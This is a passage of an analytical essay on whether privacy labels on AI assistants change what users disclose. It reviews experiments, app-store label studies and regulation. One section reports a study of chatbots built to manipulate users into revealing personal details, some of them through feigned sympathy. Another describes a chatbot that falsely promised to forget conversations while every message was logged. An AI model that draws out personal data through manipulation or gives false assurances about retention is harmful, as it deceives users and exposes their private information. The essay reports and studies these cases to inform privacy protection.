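The 41% reduction probably overstates what the same tool would do in an ordinary assistant. The interviewees gained nothing by naming their employer, so they lost nothing by removing the name, whereas a user who leaves her medication out of a question about a rash may get a less useful answer. The interviewees also edited after the conversation had ended. With ChatGPT or Claude, the company would already have the original messages by then, so the tool would have to interrupt users before they sent each message,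 as the students' panel did. Two of the students found those interruptions tedious within a single session.

### Chatbots that draw people out

The conversation itself can also work against a label by encouraging people to reveal more. In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 502 people to talk to either an ordinary chatbot or one designed to collect personal details. The data-collecting chatbots either asked for details outright, helped first and then asked, or responded with sympathy and seemed to share something in return.

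People revealed more personal information to all three kinds of chatbot than to the ordinary one. More than 90% of the people who talked to them revealed something. When the researchers instead offered people an optional form, with the promise of a more personalised chat, only 24% did.

People gave the sympathetic chatbots less personal information than the two blunter kinds, but were much less wary of them. They trusted the sympathetic chatbots about as much as the ordinary one, and no one reported feeling uncomfortable. People often found the blunter chatbots' questions irrelevant or intrusive, and some responded by lying. Zhan and colleagues checked answers against recruitment records and the conversations, and confirmed that 40 people had given false ones. Of these, 33 had talked to one of the blunter chatbots, four to a sympathetic one and three to an ordinary one.

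The lies are evidence that people act on privacy concerns while they type, at least when a question strikes them as out of place. A study that only counted how many details people typed would miss this, because a false name looks the same as a real one. But people seem to judge danger by how the conversation feels, which can mislead them, because the sympathetic chatbots were designed to collect data just as the blunt ones were.

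A label might give people something besides the chatbot's manner to consider when deciding what to disclose, but the manner might still influence them more. The experiment didn't test this, because none of the participants saw a label. The rows of the draft label, such as training and retention, would also be the same for a sympathetic chatbot and a blunt one if the same company ran both. The label would need another row to tell users that a chatbot was designed to get them talking about themselves.

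### The missing experiment

None of these studies randomly assigned half of an assistant's users to see a plain label about training, retention and human review, and then compared what the two halves typed. This is the largest gap in the evidence on whether labels would change what people reveal. The panels and editing tools helped people with particular words, and the scenario studies collected opinions.

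The closest precedent is a shopping experiment in Berlin in 2000, in which people who had signed a privacy warning told the sales bot about as much as other participants did. This suggests that labels shown at sign-up may have little effect, although the shoppers may have signed the warning without taking it in. In Epstein and Zankich's study, people admitted less when a warning appeared directly above a list of embarrassing questions, so a label's position might matter as much as its content.

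A useful experiment would compare at least four groups of users: one that sees no label, one that sees a label at sign-up, one that sees the same label beside the text box, and one whose private details the assistant underlines without offering to replace them. It would have to last for weeks so that users had time to get used to the labels, and researchers would need to ask them beforehand what they think the company does with their chats.

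Such a study would also need a lot of people. Suppose 20% of users type something about their health in a given month, and a label reduces that to 18%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 6,000 people in each group. With 60 in each group, as in the editing experiment, they could reliably detect a fall only if the label cut the share from 20% to about 4%, so they would learn almost nothing about labels from a null result.

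Only the companies that run assistants can easily reach that many users, and they could count the details without anyone reading the messages. Logs don't show what people leave out, but large random groups would have about the same number of rashes to ask about, so comparing how often each group mentions them would get around this problem.

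## When a label makes people share more or use a service more

A label can lead people to share more if it reassures them. A woman who assumed that employees read every chat may relax when she learns that they read very few, just as some users in the earlier model shared more once a label corrected an exaggerated fear. A company that tested a label on thousands of its users might find that those who saw it typed more about their health than those who didn't. The company could truthfully report that the label had changed behaviour, even though users were now giving it more data. Showing that labels change what people do therefore doesn't show that they increase protection.

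### A known chance of a leak and a vague one

In an online shopping game, precise information about a possible leak seems to have made people more willing to share. For *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff*, Erlei, Abbas and colleagues (2026) paid 610 people a fixed fee to play the game, plus a dollar for every 50 coins they earned.

Each player chose between a standard basket of products worth 20 coins and a basket personalised by an AI system, worth 35. To get the personalised basket, the player had to send the system three personal details. She then bargained with a pricing algorithm over a product worth 150 coins to her. The algorithm's asking price was normally 100 coins, but it rose to 130 if her details had leaked to the seller, so a leak could cost her 30 coins.

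Some players had to send their age, gender and income range. Others sent measures of their preferences, such as how willing they were to take risks. A neutral group also sent their age, gender and income range, but faced no leak. Instead, a lottery decided whether those who had used the AI paid a 30-coin surcharge. The same money was at stake in every group, so any extra reluctance in the leak groups should reflect how people felt about leaks, not just about losing 30 coins.

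The researchers told half of the players that the probability of the loss was 30%, and the other half only that it was between 10% and 50%. At 30%, the expected loss is 9 coins, so the AI basket is worth 26 coins on average, 6 more than the standard one. Even at 50%, the two baskets are worth the same, so a player who cared only about average winnings would have no reason to avoid the AI.

| What could cost players 30 coins | Used the AI when told 30% | Used the AI when told 10% to 50% |
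|---|---|---|
| A random surcharge | About half | 56% |
| A leak of their preferences | About half | 42% |
| A leak of their age, gender and income range | About half | 34% |

The threat of a leak made no measurable difference to use when people knew its probability. When they knew only a range, the threat lowered use by 14 percentage points for data on preferences and 22 points for demographic details. The difference between those two drops could easily be due to chance.

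Afterwards, players in the leak groups expected to feel much more betrayed by a leak than players in the neutral group expected to feel by the surcharge. The difference was about one point on a five-point scale, and players who knew the odds felt about the same as those who had only a range. A study of only the players who knew the odds might have reported a privacy paradox, because those in the leak group said they minded leaks but used the AI as much as those in the neutral group. Players who had only a range said they minded leaks too, and they acted on those feelings.

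This contrast is less certain than it looks because Erlei and colleagues don't report a test of whether the two halves of the experiment differed. They report only a significant effect in one half and no significant effect in the other. If exactly half of the players in every known-probability group used the AI, the difference between the halves would only just be statistically significant.

Erlei and colleagues suggest that people who saw a range assumed something close to the worst. At 50%, the AI basket has no advantage on average, so even a slight dislike of leaks would lead a player to reject it. At 30%, a player would have to mind the threat of a leak as much as losing six coins, or 12 cents, to reject it. But the neutral group didn't become more cautious when the odds were vague, so this explanation requires players to be more pessimistic about leaks than about lotteries. The researchers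 asked players to estimate the odds, which could show whether the explanation is right, but they don't report the answers.

About 50% of players who were told the exact probability of a leak used the AI, compared with 38% of those given only a range. Suppose 1,000 people behave the same way when the true probability is 30%. If they have only a range, 380 use the AI and about 114 suffer a leak. If a label gives the exact figure, 500 use it and about 150 suffer a leak, which is 36 more even though everyone is better informed.

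Other labels may not have this effect. The figure in the experiment was in the middle of the range, and nobody tested whether a precise 45% would also attract more people than a range. Real labels also seldom give probabilities, and a company can't know the odds of a future breach. It does know what share of conversations its employees read last year, so the row for human review could include that figure. The figure might still mislead some users, because employees could read a much larger share of conversations from someone whose questions often trigger the company's safety systems.

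A label that says a company "may share data with partners" gives readers something more like the vague range. Some readers will first learn of any danger from the label. The experiment can't show how they would react, because every participant had read about the possible loss and correctly answered four questions about the rules before playing.

*The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* argues nearly the opposite about uncertainty, that people share information they would prefer to protect because the danger is too vague to act on. Erlei and colleagues cite two studies that give some support to this view. In one, people put a lower value on their information when they were unsure who would receive it and why. In the other, people preferred not to know the odds of a privacy violation when it involved a loss. Perhaps vagueness deters people when they have a specific harm in mind, as the players did,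 and otherwise makes the harm easier to ignore. If so, a label that mentions a danger without giving its likelihood could deter people more than one that gives a precise figure or doesn't mention the danger at all.

### What people would pay for a perfect label

Before a second round with a new AI system and a new seller, players could bid between 0 and 30 coins for a label that identified safe systems and so removed any chance of a leak. A computer then drew a random price from the same range. Players who had bid at least that much bought the label at the drawn price, and the others paid nothing and did not get it. Under these rules, players do best by bidding exactly what the label is worth to them.

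The label shouldn't have been worth more than 15 coins to anyone, because a player could safely take the 35-coin basket with it and could always take the 20-coin one without it. Someone who had avoided the AI only because of the possible loss should have bid 15. Someone who had used the AI anyway should have bid less, because she had shown she would accept the risk. With a 30% risk, she should have bid 9 coins, plus whatever avoiding the leak itself was worth to her.

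AI users bid 17.7 coins on average, and non-users bid 13.6. Erlei and colleagues interpret this as strong demand for transparency and a willingness among users to overpay for certainty.

The average bid was about 15.6 coins, close to the theoretical maximum of 15. But the researchers had set the upper limit at twice the best possible bid, so 15 was also the middle of the permitted range, and people who picked numbers at random would have averaged about the same. If people could have bid up to 60 coins, random bids would have averaged 30, and an average near 15 would have been better evidence that players had worked out what the label was worth.

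The bids are also weak evidence about privacy in particular. The averages include the neutral group, who bid about as much as everyone else even though they faced no leak and were bidding to avoid the surcharge lottery.

The four-coin difference between users and non-users is too large to put down to chance, so players weren't just guessing. But it is in the opposite direction to the one the theory predicts. Users may have been keener to use the AI again. Some non-users may not have wanted to send their details to an AI system even if nothing leaked, in which case the label was worth nothing to them.

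Overbidding also cost very little. A player who valued the label at 15 coins but bid 17.7 would overpay only if the random price fell between those two amounts. That would happen 9% of the time, and she would then lose 1.35 coins on average. Averaged over all possible prices, the mistake would cost her about a quarter of a cent.

Players' bids after the leaks are better evidence that people value protection. Erlei and colleagues told players whether their details had leaked and let them change their bids. Players whose details had leaked raised their bids by 3.65 coins if the leak involved their preferences and by 2.86 coins if it involved their demographic details. Players who had lost the surcharge lottery hardly changed their bids, although they had lost the same amount of money.

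Even a high bid wouldn't show that someone would heed a real label. The label in the study was closer to a guarantee because it removed the danger for anyone who bought it, whereas a person who reads that a company trains on her chats still has to decide what to do. The researchers describe their results as an upper bound on what verified labels could achieve. App-store labels, many of which are wrong, offer far less certainty.

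In the second round, 80% of the people who had bought the label used the AI, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. Sharing more was sensible, since the label had removed the danger. But the label may not have caused the whole difference, because people who liked the AI had bid more and so were more likely to get the label. Comparing people who had bid the same amount would solve this problem, because only the random price determined which of them got the label.

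A similar problem affects the finding that people who had suffered a leak were much more likely to use the AI in the second round. Erlei and colleagues suggest that these people may have become used or resigned to leaks. But only people who had used the AI in the first round could suffer a leak, so the comparison is partly between people who liked the AI and people who didn't.

### Control that reassures too much

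A privacy label on an AI assistant would probably direct users to a control, such as the setting for whether their chats are used for training. Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein found in *Misplaced Confidences* that feeling in control can make people share more even when they are no safer.

Brandimarte and colleagues invited 132 students to answer questions for a new campus networking site. They told one group that the site would publish everyone's profile, and the other that it would publish a randomly chosen half. Students in the second group were half as likely to have their profiles published, yet they answered only 61.5% of the intrusive questions, compared with 80.8% in the first group. The researchers argue that the random selection made students feel less in control of what became public.

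The students probably weren't just putting less effort into profiles that might never appear, because both groups wrote about as much when answering open-ended questions about their courses, and the gap was larger for intrusive questions than for harmless ones. It is harder to rule out that the lottery seemed odd and made students suspicious of the site.

In a second experiment, with 200 students, the site was open either to students only or to both students and faculty. When publication depended on a lottery, students answered fewer intrusive questions if faculty could see the answers, but the larger audience made much less difference when publication was certain. Brandimarte and colleagues suggest that students who felt in control of publication paid less attention to who would read their answers.

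The third experiment most resembled a privacy setting. The researchers asked 134 students ten yes-or-no questions about behaviour such as stealing, lying and taking drugs, and said they planned to publish the answers anonymously. Some students read that answering a question gave permission to publish it. Others could tick a box to allow publication, either once for all their answers or separately for each question. All the students could keep an answer private by skipping the question, so the boxes gave those students an extra way to refuse.

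Every student who saw the single box ticked it. In one version, the researchers also asked to publish students' gender, age and country of birth, which would make the students much easier to identify. Every student in that group agreed to all three. The share of questions whose answers the researchers could publish was about 25 percentage points higher with a single box than with no box, and 36 points higher with a box for each question. Inertia can't explain this, because leaving a box empty kept the answers private.

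The boxes also lowered students' reported privacy concern, but this accounts for only a small part of the effect. Adjusting for concern reduced the increase from 25 to 22 points with a single box and from 36 to 30 with a box for each question. Some students may have ticked the boxes because a researcher politely asked them to, which would make this experiment weaker evidence of how people respond to a company's settings.

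Control over one use of data can still distract people from uses they can't control. One student who tried the privacy panel stopped disguising details after opting out of training. Similarly, MIT students became slightly less careful after reading a reassuring passage about encryption. A label could reduce this risk by stating next to the training switch what the switch doesn't turn off, such as employees' access to chats.

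### Comparison, delay and tone

People may also judge a privacy notice by what they saw before it. *Sleights of privacy*, a set of experiments that Adjerid and colleagues published in 2013, found that a notice's effect on sharing depended on comparisons even when the danger stayed the same. In one experiment, according to China Daily's *Privacy decisions are prone to error* (2013), the researchers asked people to evaluate professors and answer questions about cheating. The researchers found that simple misdirections, such as a short delay between the notice and the questions, could weaken the notice's effect.

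In *Gone in 15 Seconds*, Acquisti, Adjerid and Brandimarte (2013) concluded from this work that even simpler notices and more usable controls might not improve people's decisions. Many apps show new users a tour of their features. If an assistant showed its label before such a tour, users would type their first message far more than 15 seconds after seeing the label.

Comparing a label with its earlier version could also lead people to share more with the company that protects them less. Suppose one assistant cuts its retention period from five years to one and announces the change on its label, while a rival has always deleted chats after 30 days. Users of the first assistant may share more because they see an improvement, even though chats are safer with the rival, whose label hasn't changed.

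Adjerid, Peer and Acquisti (2018), in *Beyond the Privacy Paradox*, tested whether such comparisons matter as much in real decisions as in imagined ones. They had people complete two surveys in a row. Some people had less protection in the first survey, where the researchers said they would link answers to a personal email address (LSE Business Review, *The paradox of wanting privacy but behaving as if it didn't matter*, 2018). The protection in the second survey could then seem like an improvement to them but not to others.

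Actual differences in protection affected real choices less than hypothetical ones, while apparent improvements and declines in protection affected real choices more. If this is generally true, surveys that ask people how they would respond to a label overestimate the effect of the facts on the label and underestimate the effect of how those facts are presented.

A German replication didn't support the second half of this finding. Hermes, Hillebrand and colleagues (2020), in *Objective versus Relative Risk in Privacy Decision Making*, found that real and apparent differences in protection each affected what students said they would share, but not what they actually shared. The researchers suggest that effects on actual sharing may exist but be impossible to observe in people as sensitive about privacy as their students. That would be hard to test, and a simpler explanation is that these effects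 aren't very reliable. In both studies, hypothetical answers were a poor guide to how people responded to changes in protection.

A privacy notice meant to reassure people can also alarm them. *The Bulletproof Glass Effect* (Brough, Norton and colleagues, 2022) reports a field study and five online experiments on how consumers respond to privacy notices. The American Marketing Association's 2023 summary, which has the same title, reports that notices could lower people's trust and make them less willing to buy. The name presumably refers to the way bulletproof glass in a shop can make customers think about robbers.

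The effect disappeared when the notice included phrases such as "We care about your privacy", according to WPTV's *Push for tighter cybersecurity has side effects for workers, shoppers*. Brough pointed out that these phrases give consumers no legal protection. A company that described its safeguards in dry language could therefore lose customers to one that used warmer language and had the same safeguards, or perhaps fewer. This is a good reason for a standard label to allow only fixed rows and factual answers.

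### A chatbot that promised to forget

A chatbot can also offer reassurance about its own memory. In *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel, 2025), 127 Americans talked to a chatbot twice, about a day apart. It introduced itself to half of them as a friendly stranger that wouldn't remember the conversation, and to the rest as a companion that would remember them. The companion group's second session displayed the first conversation. One session was about loneliness and relationships, and the other was about hobbies and tastes.

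When the emotional questions came first, people were more comfortable with the stranger than with the companion (about 5.9 versus 5.2 out of 7). When those questions came on the second day, comfort no longer differed significantly, and people enjoyed talking to the companion more. A promise to forget may therefore matter most before people have got to know a chatbot.

People wrote an average of 84 words to the stranger and 71 to the companion, but this difference could be due to chance. Cox and colleagues didn't examine what anyone had written, so they can't tell whether people revealed more. Some said they had, including one participant who wrote, "It wouldn't remember anything so I YOLO'd and shared personal info."

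The promise was misleading, because the researchers had logged every message from both groups. They used the logs only to fix technical problems and count words, and did not read them. But a participant who said he was honest because his thoughts "were not collected and saved" was mistaken. A user could make the same mistake with a real assistant, because a company can keep messages on its servers that its chatbot can't recall in the next conversation. An accurate "No memory" label could still leave her wrongly believing that the company doesn't keep her messages.

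The promise not to save anything may also have led participants to expect a more personal conversation. One participant who heard it was surprised when the chatbot asked only broad questions about his tastes. A prominent privacy notice might likewise make users think an assistant is a suitable place for secrets.

The experiment can't isolate the effect of the promise because the two chatbots also described their relationship with the user differently, and the stranger said that forgetting would help it avoid judging people. It also had no ordinary chatbot for comparison, so the difference in comfort could mean that the stranger reassured people, that the companion unsettled them, or both.

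### Informed choice or misplaced trust

Brandimarte and colleagues acknowledge that there is usually no objective standard for how much a person should reveal, so they look at what makes people reveal more. If people share more because of something that doesn't affect the risk, such as a box to tick, and ignore something that does, such as whether readers could identify them, their trust is probably misplaced.

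Researchers could apply this test to labels by changing the facts and the tone separately. In an invented example, 20% of users describe their symptoms to each of two assistants. The first assistant deletes chats after 30 days, and no employee reads them. The second keeps chats for years and lets employees read them. If accurate labels raise the share to 26% on the first and lower it to 14% on the second, people are responding to the facts, even though the average is still 20%. If the share rises to 26% on both, the labels have reassured people without helping them tell the assistants apart. Adding "We care about your privacy" to either label shouldn't change the figures.

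Asking people what they now believe would also help. A woman might type more after opting out of training because she no longer has to worry that a model will learn from her chats, or because she wrongly thinks employees can no longer read them. Her messages would look the same in both cases, but she would be making an informed choice only in the first.

By these standards, the players who knew the odds of a leak made the most clearly informed choices in these experiments. The stated odds were accurate, the players had shown that they understood the rules, and the AI basket was worth more on average. The people who confided in the chatbot because they thought nobody was saving their words were relying on a false belief, even if they felt comfortable.

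With a real assistant, researchers could correct such beliefs afterwards and offer users an easy way to delete what they had typed. If many of the people who had shared more then deleted their messages, the label had probably reassured them too much. If few did, the result would be harder to interpret, because the rest might be content with what they had shared or might doubt that deleting it would help.

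## The case for labels if users do not react, and the alternatives

A privacy label could protect people who never read it. Suppose a company lets contractors read chats with users' names attached, then stops because it would have to disclose the practice on a new label. An experiment comparing users who saw the label with users who didn't would find no effect, because both groups would benefit equally. Weak results from studies of users therefore don't settle whether labels are worth having.

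### Companies that change what they must publish

A company that has to describe its practices may dislike how they look in print, or may discover some of them for the first time. The economist Ginger Zhe Jin gives an example from water utilities in *Mandated Disclosure May Have Flaws, But It Still Has Value* (2015). After a rule made utilities tell customers about contaminants, large utilities cut their total violations by 30% to 44% and their more serious health violations by 40% to 57%. Customers probably didn't force this change, since few can switch suppliers.

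Jin also describes dialysis centres where fewer patients died after the centres received poor public ratings, although the ratings didn't affect how many patients they treated. Some of that improvement may have been luck, because a centre that has had an unusually bad year tends to do better the next year. The water figures are more convincing, but in that case publication made utilities obey legal limits that already existed, and few laws limit how many days an AI assistant may keep a chat.

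Some app developers have reacted in the same way. For *The Overview of Privacy Labels and their Compatibility with Privacy Policies* (2023), researchers emailed 30,000 Android developers and got 889 usable replies. One developer had removed Google's analytics and advertising code from an app and then updated its label. Another, surveyed by Khedkar, Soliman and Schlichtig (2026) for *Challenges in Android Data Disclosure*, tried to avoid the work of Google's form by collecting no data, even though this made the app worse. An AI assistant can't do that, because it has to receive what users type before it can answer.

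Companies can also respond by changing the label instead of the practice. Some developers quoted in *Unpacking Privacy Labels* (2023) believed that Google checks for undeclared data collection but not for over-declaration, so they declared everything. Of the developers who told the researchers that they collected no data, 41% had labels that listed some. Part of this gap may exist because developers don't count data collected by advertising code in their apps. If every AI company declared every possible use as a precaution, the labels would be useless for comparing assistants.

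Companies can also use timing to avoid disclosure. *App Privacy Label Disclosure and Demand* (2022), an earlier version of Garg and Telang's study, found that developers were strategic about updates when they collected more intrusive data. Apple required a label only at an app's next update, so developers could keep the information off the app's page by waiting to update. A fixed deadline for every assistant would remove that option.

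Bad publicity doesn't always deter a company either. Anthropic announced its switch to training by default in advance, and still went ahead.

### What developers did after Apple restricted tracking

In *The Impact of Apple's App Tracking Transparency on App Monetization*, Reinhold Kesler examined whether app developers responded to Apple's tracking prompt by charging users instead of relying on advertising. He followed more than 580,000 iPhone apps through 2021, using Android apps for comparison, and found small effects.

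Kesler published a much longer version in July 2026, with data from the following four years. According to PPC Land, Kesler estimates that the prompt raised the share of apps with an upfront price by only 0.071 percentage points. What developers said about their data collection changed more. Among apps that survived until 2025, the share whose Apple label disclosed any data collection rose from 16.9% to 40.9%, and the share that disclosed data linked to a user's identity rose from 10.4% to 24.1%.

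Much of that rise may have come from more apps having labels. Most apps had no label in 2021, but 85% had one by 2025. If the percentages are shares of all surviving apps, as they seem to be, an app without a label counts as disclosing nothing. Suppose that 40% of those apps had labels in 2021 and 85% in 2025. The share of *labelled* apps that disclosed data collection would have risen from 42% to 48%.

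In 2025, about 25% of the apps Kesler had followed since 2021 disclosed linked data, compared with 37% of the others, most of which had arrived after the prompt. Missing labels could again explain the difference, because new apps must have a label and old ones that never update don't need one. If a third of the older apps had no label, about 37% of those with labels would have disclosed linked data too.

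A change in the kind of data collected is harder to explain this way. Newer apps more often disclosed collecting contact information, such as names and email addresses. Companies can use these details to recognise a person without Apple's advertising identifier, which the prompt lets users withhold. But apps also collect them when people open an account, so the increase doesn't prove that developers were working around the rule.

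None of this is good evidence about labels alone. The prompt, unlike a label, took away an identifier that many apps used for advertising, so developers had a reason to change even if nobody cared what their labels disclosed. Kesler's data also begin in February 2021, two months after Apple introduced labels, so he cannot compare apps before and after the labels.

Other studies of the prompt differ about how developers adapted. *A Dollar for Your Data* (Hueller, Novelli and colleagues, 2025) found that apps which had relied most on connected data cut back on it after the prompt, relative to their Android counterparts. *Goodbye Tracking?* (Binns, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2022) found that apps contained about as many tracking libraries as before, and that some had begun to identify phones by their technical characteristics, another way to track people. Both findings can be true, since an app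 can send less data through a library without removing it.

### Readers who act for other people

Privacy labels could help users who never read them, just as restaurant inspections help diners who never see the kitchen. One journalist could read the labels of five AI assistants and tell a million readers which one keeps chats the longest. A school could rule out assistants that train on pupils' work, and a regulator could look for companies whose answers on the label had changed.

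Standard labels make this work much easier. Khatun and Bello could check 6,051 Android apps partly because every label used the same 14 categories of data. King and colleagues had no such labels for AI assistants, so they had to read 28 documents to compare six companies. A compulsory label with fixed rows would let outsiders repeat that comparison every month and notice when a company quietly extended its retention period.

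In *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure* (2015), an essay in The Regulatory Review, Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider object that such intermediaries are substitutes for compulsory disclosure and don't need it. This is true of a toaster, which a magazine can buy and test, but the magazine would need a company to disclose whether it trains on deleted chats, because reviewers can't test that themselves.

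A better objection is that intermediaries can spread a false label's errors to people who would never have seen the label. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, has recommended that Google tell shoppers that developers fill in the labels themselves. It also wants Google to publish quarterly reports on what Google does about apps whose labels don't match their privacy policies.

Large organisations may also do less for ordinary users than their buying power suggests. An employer usually buys a business version of an assistant, which typically keeps chats out of training by default, so its choice puts little pressure on the developer to change the consumer version.

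### What a false label costs

A label also gives regulators a specific statement to check, such as "We keep chats for 30 days." A promise to keep chats "as long as necessary" is difficult to disprove.

In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission, which acts against companies that deceive consumers, settled a case against Flo Health, the maker of a period-tracking app. The commission alleged that Flo had promised to keep health data private and then shared some of it with companies including Facebook and Google. Flo agreed to get users' consent before sharing their health data, but the settlement included no fine. The case concerned Flo's own privacy promises rather than an app-store label, but a company that posts a false label makes the same kind of false promise.

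The threat of liability is weak if companies rarely get caught. Kesler, Skiera and colleagues (2024), in *Existence, Antecedents and Consequences of Non-Compliance in Mobile App Markets*, compared the labels of 852 apps with records from an advertising platform. About 40% of the apps had sent advertisers a device identifier at least once without disclosing it on their label, and popular apps were no less likely to do this than others.

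Kesler and colleagues estimate that these apps earned about 10% more from advertising on Apple's platform, and 70% more on Google's, than they would have without the identifier. These increases overstate the gain from lying, because a developer could also have kept sending the identifier and admitted it. Suppose an Android app earns $100,000 a year without the identifier and $170,000 with it. If an honest label drove away 13% of its users, the developer would lose about $22,000 a year, so lying is worth that much rather than $70,000. With a one-in-twenty chance of getting caught, a fine of about $440,000 would cancel the gain.

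If users ignored labels completely, a developer would gain nothing by lying on one. Liability therefore needs to be strongest where users do react. Where they don't, false labels are more likely to come from carelessness, which is common. Of the 41 developers in the survey by Khedkar and colleagues, 15 didn't sort their data into Google's categories. Some had concluded that their apps collected nothing, while others may have guessed.

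The law may make apps somewhat more likely to keep the promises on their labels. Apps broke those promises about four percentage points less often with users in the European Union, where privacy fines can be large. However, Europeans may also refuse tracking more often, which would leave apps with fewer identifiers to send.

### What companies already have to tell users

Laws on AI assistants require companies to tell people that they are dealing with an AI and, separately, to explain what happens to their data. These two duties are easy to confuse, but a company can comply with the first without telling users anything about training, retention or human review.

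| Rule | Duty to say "this is an AI" | Duty to explain data use |
|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | No general duty | Companies must state their purposes, who receives the data, and how long they keep it or how they decide |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Yes, unless it is obvious; applies from 2 August 2026 | No general duty |
| EU AI Act, Article 53 | No | Developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training data, and the official template asks about users' interactions with the model |
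| California Consumer Privacy Act | No | Covered businesses must state what they collect, why, whether they sell or share it, and how long they keep it or how they decide |
| California's companion chatbot law (SB 243) | Yes, if a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human | No general duty |
| California's training data law (AB 2013) | No | Developers must publish a summary of their training data, including whether it contains personal information |
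| Apple's App Store | No general duty | Apps need a privacy label, and need permission before they send personal data to another company's AI |
| Google Play | No general duty | Apps need a label on the data they collect and share, and why |

The GDPR comes closest to requiring the label sketched at the start. A company that trains on chats must disclose training as a purpose for using the data, along with how long it keeps the data and who receives it. Breaking these rules can bring a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But the company can put these disclosures in a long policy. The GDPR requires clear language, but standard icons that give an overview are optional.

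Human review is the clearest omission. Neither the GDPR's list nor California's has a separate heading for employees who read chats. A company might mention these employees under its purposes, or describe outside contractors as recipients, but users have no fixed place to check whether people read their chats.

The two training summaries help researchers more than users. They describe the data used to train an existing model, but a woman about to describe her rash needs to know whether the company will train on *this* conversation and how to refuse.

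### Whether disclosure crowds out better rules

Ben-Shahar's case against compulsory disclosure rests partly on his experiment with Chilton, in which simpler notices failed to change what people revealed. He and Schneider also argue that each new notice takes attention from the others. Their example is a US regulator's redesigned mortgage form, which did well in laboratory tests. Borrowers receive it in a stack of at least 50 forms, so few are likely to read it as carefully as the people in the tests did.

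Their more serious charge is that disclosure replaces rules that would work. Companies accept disclosure because they prefer it to stricter regulation, as Ben-Shahar told Congress. It also lets lawmakers say that they have acted. He would start from the harm instead. If the harm is fraud after a data breach, for example, the law could insure people against their losses.

The legal scholar Eric Orts defends disclosure, but concedes in *Defending Disclosure*, also in The Regulatory Review, that it is often a political compromise that keeps more effective rules from being considered. The two sides agree that this happens but disagree about whether to abandon disclosure.

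Jin's reply is the strongest because disclosure doesn't have to work through consumers, as her example of water utilities suggests. She adds that every regulation crowds out others, and that the alternatives also have problems. When Maricopa County in Arizona let restaurants decide whether to post their hygiene grades, about 58% of inspections led to a posted grade. Of the restaurants that didn't post one, 48% had earned an A, so diners could infer little from a missing grade. If labels for AI assistants were voluntary, users might likewise infer little from a missing label.

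Ben-Shahar and Schneider's *Response to Disclosurites* answers that a few modest successes don't outweigh a long record of failure. But it limits its criticism to notices that one party to a transaction gives the other, and exempts reports to regulators. Its objection would mostly not apply to a label that an AI company had to file with a regulator, who checked it and published the results.

Privacy law also has examples of disclosure rules that did not displace stricter ones. The GDPR requires notices, but also limits how long companies may keep data, restricts new uses of it and requires protective defaults. California also bars covered businesses from keeping personal information longer than is reasonably necessary. These limits are vague, and a regulator may find it easier to check that a notice exists than to decide whether five years is too long to keep data. In *TMI?*, the law professor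 Ryan Bubb recommends testing which disclosures work instead of presuming for or against all of them. For labels on AI assistants, that would include testing whether companies change their practices in response.

### Protections that don't depend on reading

A protective default, such as leaving training off unless a user turns it on, covers people who never look at a label. Evidence from settings and sign-up screens suggests that many users would keep it, which would leave providers with fewer chats to train on. If 7% of a million users opt out of training, the company can use the chats of 930,000 people. If it had to ask first and 10% agreed, it could use the chats of only 100,000. Providers may be able to accept that loss, since Anthropic used to ask first. But Anthropic gave up that policy, so it evidently thought the extra data was worth having.

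Short retention limits the damage from a data breach. At a steady rate of use, a company that deletes conversations after 30 days holds about a sixtieth of what it would hold if it kept them for five years. But users lose conversations they may want to return to, and the company loses records it could use to investigate abuse.

| Measure | Likely cost to users | Likely cost to providers |
|---|---|---|
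| Training off by default | Models may improve more slowly at the tasks they care about | Most of the chats they now train on |
| Deletion after 30 days | Old conversations disappear unless users save them | Less evidence of abuse and faults |
| No advertising based on health chats | Possibly higher prices or fewer free messages | Lost revenue, and the work of identifying those chats |
| Sealed mode | Finding and choosing it, and less help from memories of other chats | Separate storage, stricter access controls and outside reviews |

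Limits on use forbid a company to do certain things with data, regardless of how it obtained the data. Kesler's study suggests why such limits could matter. If developers did replace Apple's identifier with email addresses, a ban on one identifier only changed their method, whereas a ban on building advertising profiles would have covered both methods. Such limits are hard to enforce because regulators would have to inspect what happens on a company's servers.

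Who writes the limits also matters. Apple sells advertising itself, and competition authorities in France and Italy fined it over how its tracking rule treated other companies. Apple agreed in August 2026 to change the rule after a German investigation, according to Subscription Insider's *Apple to Change App Tracking Rules After German Probe*.

In *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI*, Christakis proposes combining several of these protections in a "sealed mode", a separate part of an assistant for sensitive subjects such as health. The company would not use these conversations for advertising or, apart from narrow safety exceptions, for training. It would delete them quickly by default. Employees could read them only in exceptional cases, under set criteria, and the system would log their access for independent reviewers.

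Unlike a temporary chat, sealed mode could remember earlier conversations. A woman could ask about her rash again a week later, and the assistant would know which drug she was taking, but it would not mention the drug when she asked for a recipe. She could also see and delete what it remembered. Deleting data quickly would make this memory less useful, though, so the company would have to keep some health details for longer than the conversations they came from.

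The protections would be more than promises if the technology enforced them. Christakis points to Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which processes AI requests on servers designed so that Apple can't see or keep the data, and to a similar system that Meta describes for WhatsApp. These examples suggest that sealed mode is feasible, but they don't show what it would cost to run for a popular assistant with a long memory. Stricter limits on access could make it harder to notice a user who is planning to hurt someone.

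Part of the problem with labels also applies to sealed mode. Christakis describes it as a clearly labelled option, so users would have to notice it, understand it and choose it before they typed anything sensitive. Many conversations turn to health only after they have begun. Someone asking for help with a letter to her employer may explain halfway through that she has been ill. The assistant could detect this and offer to move the conversation to sealed mode, but the company would already have the details and would need a rule for deleting them from the ordinary chat.
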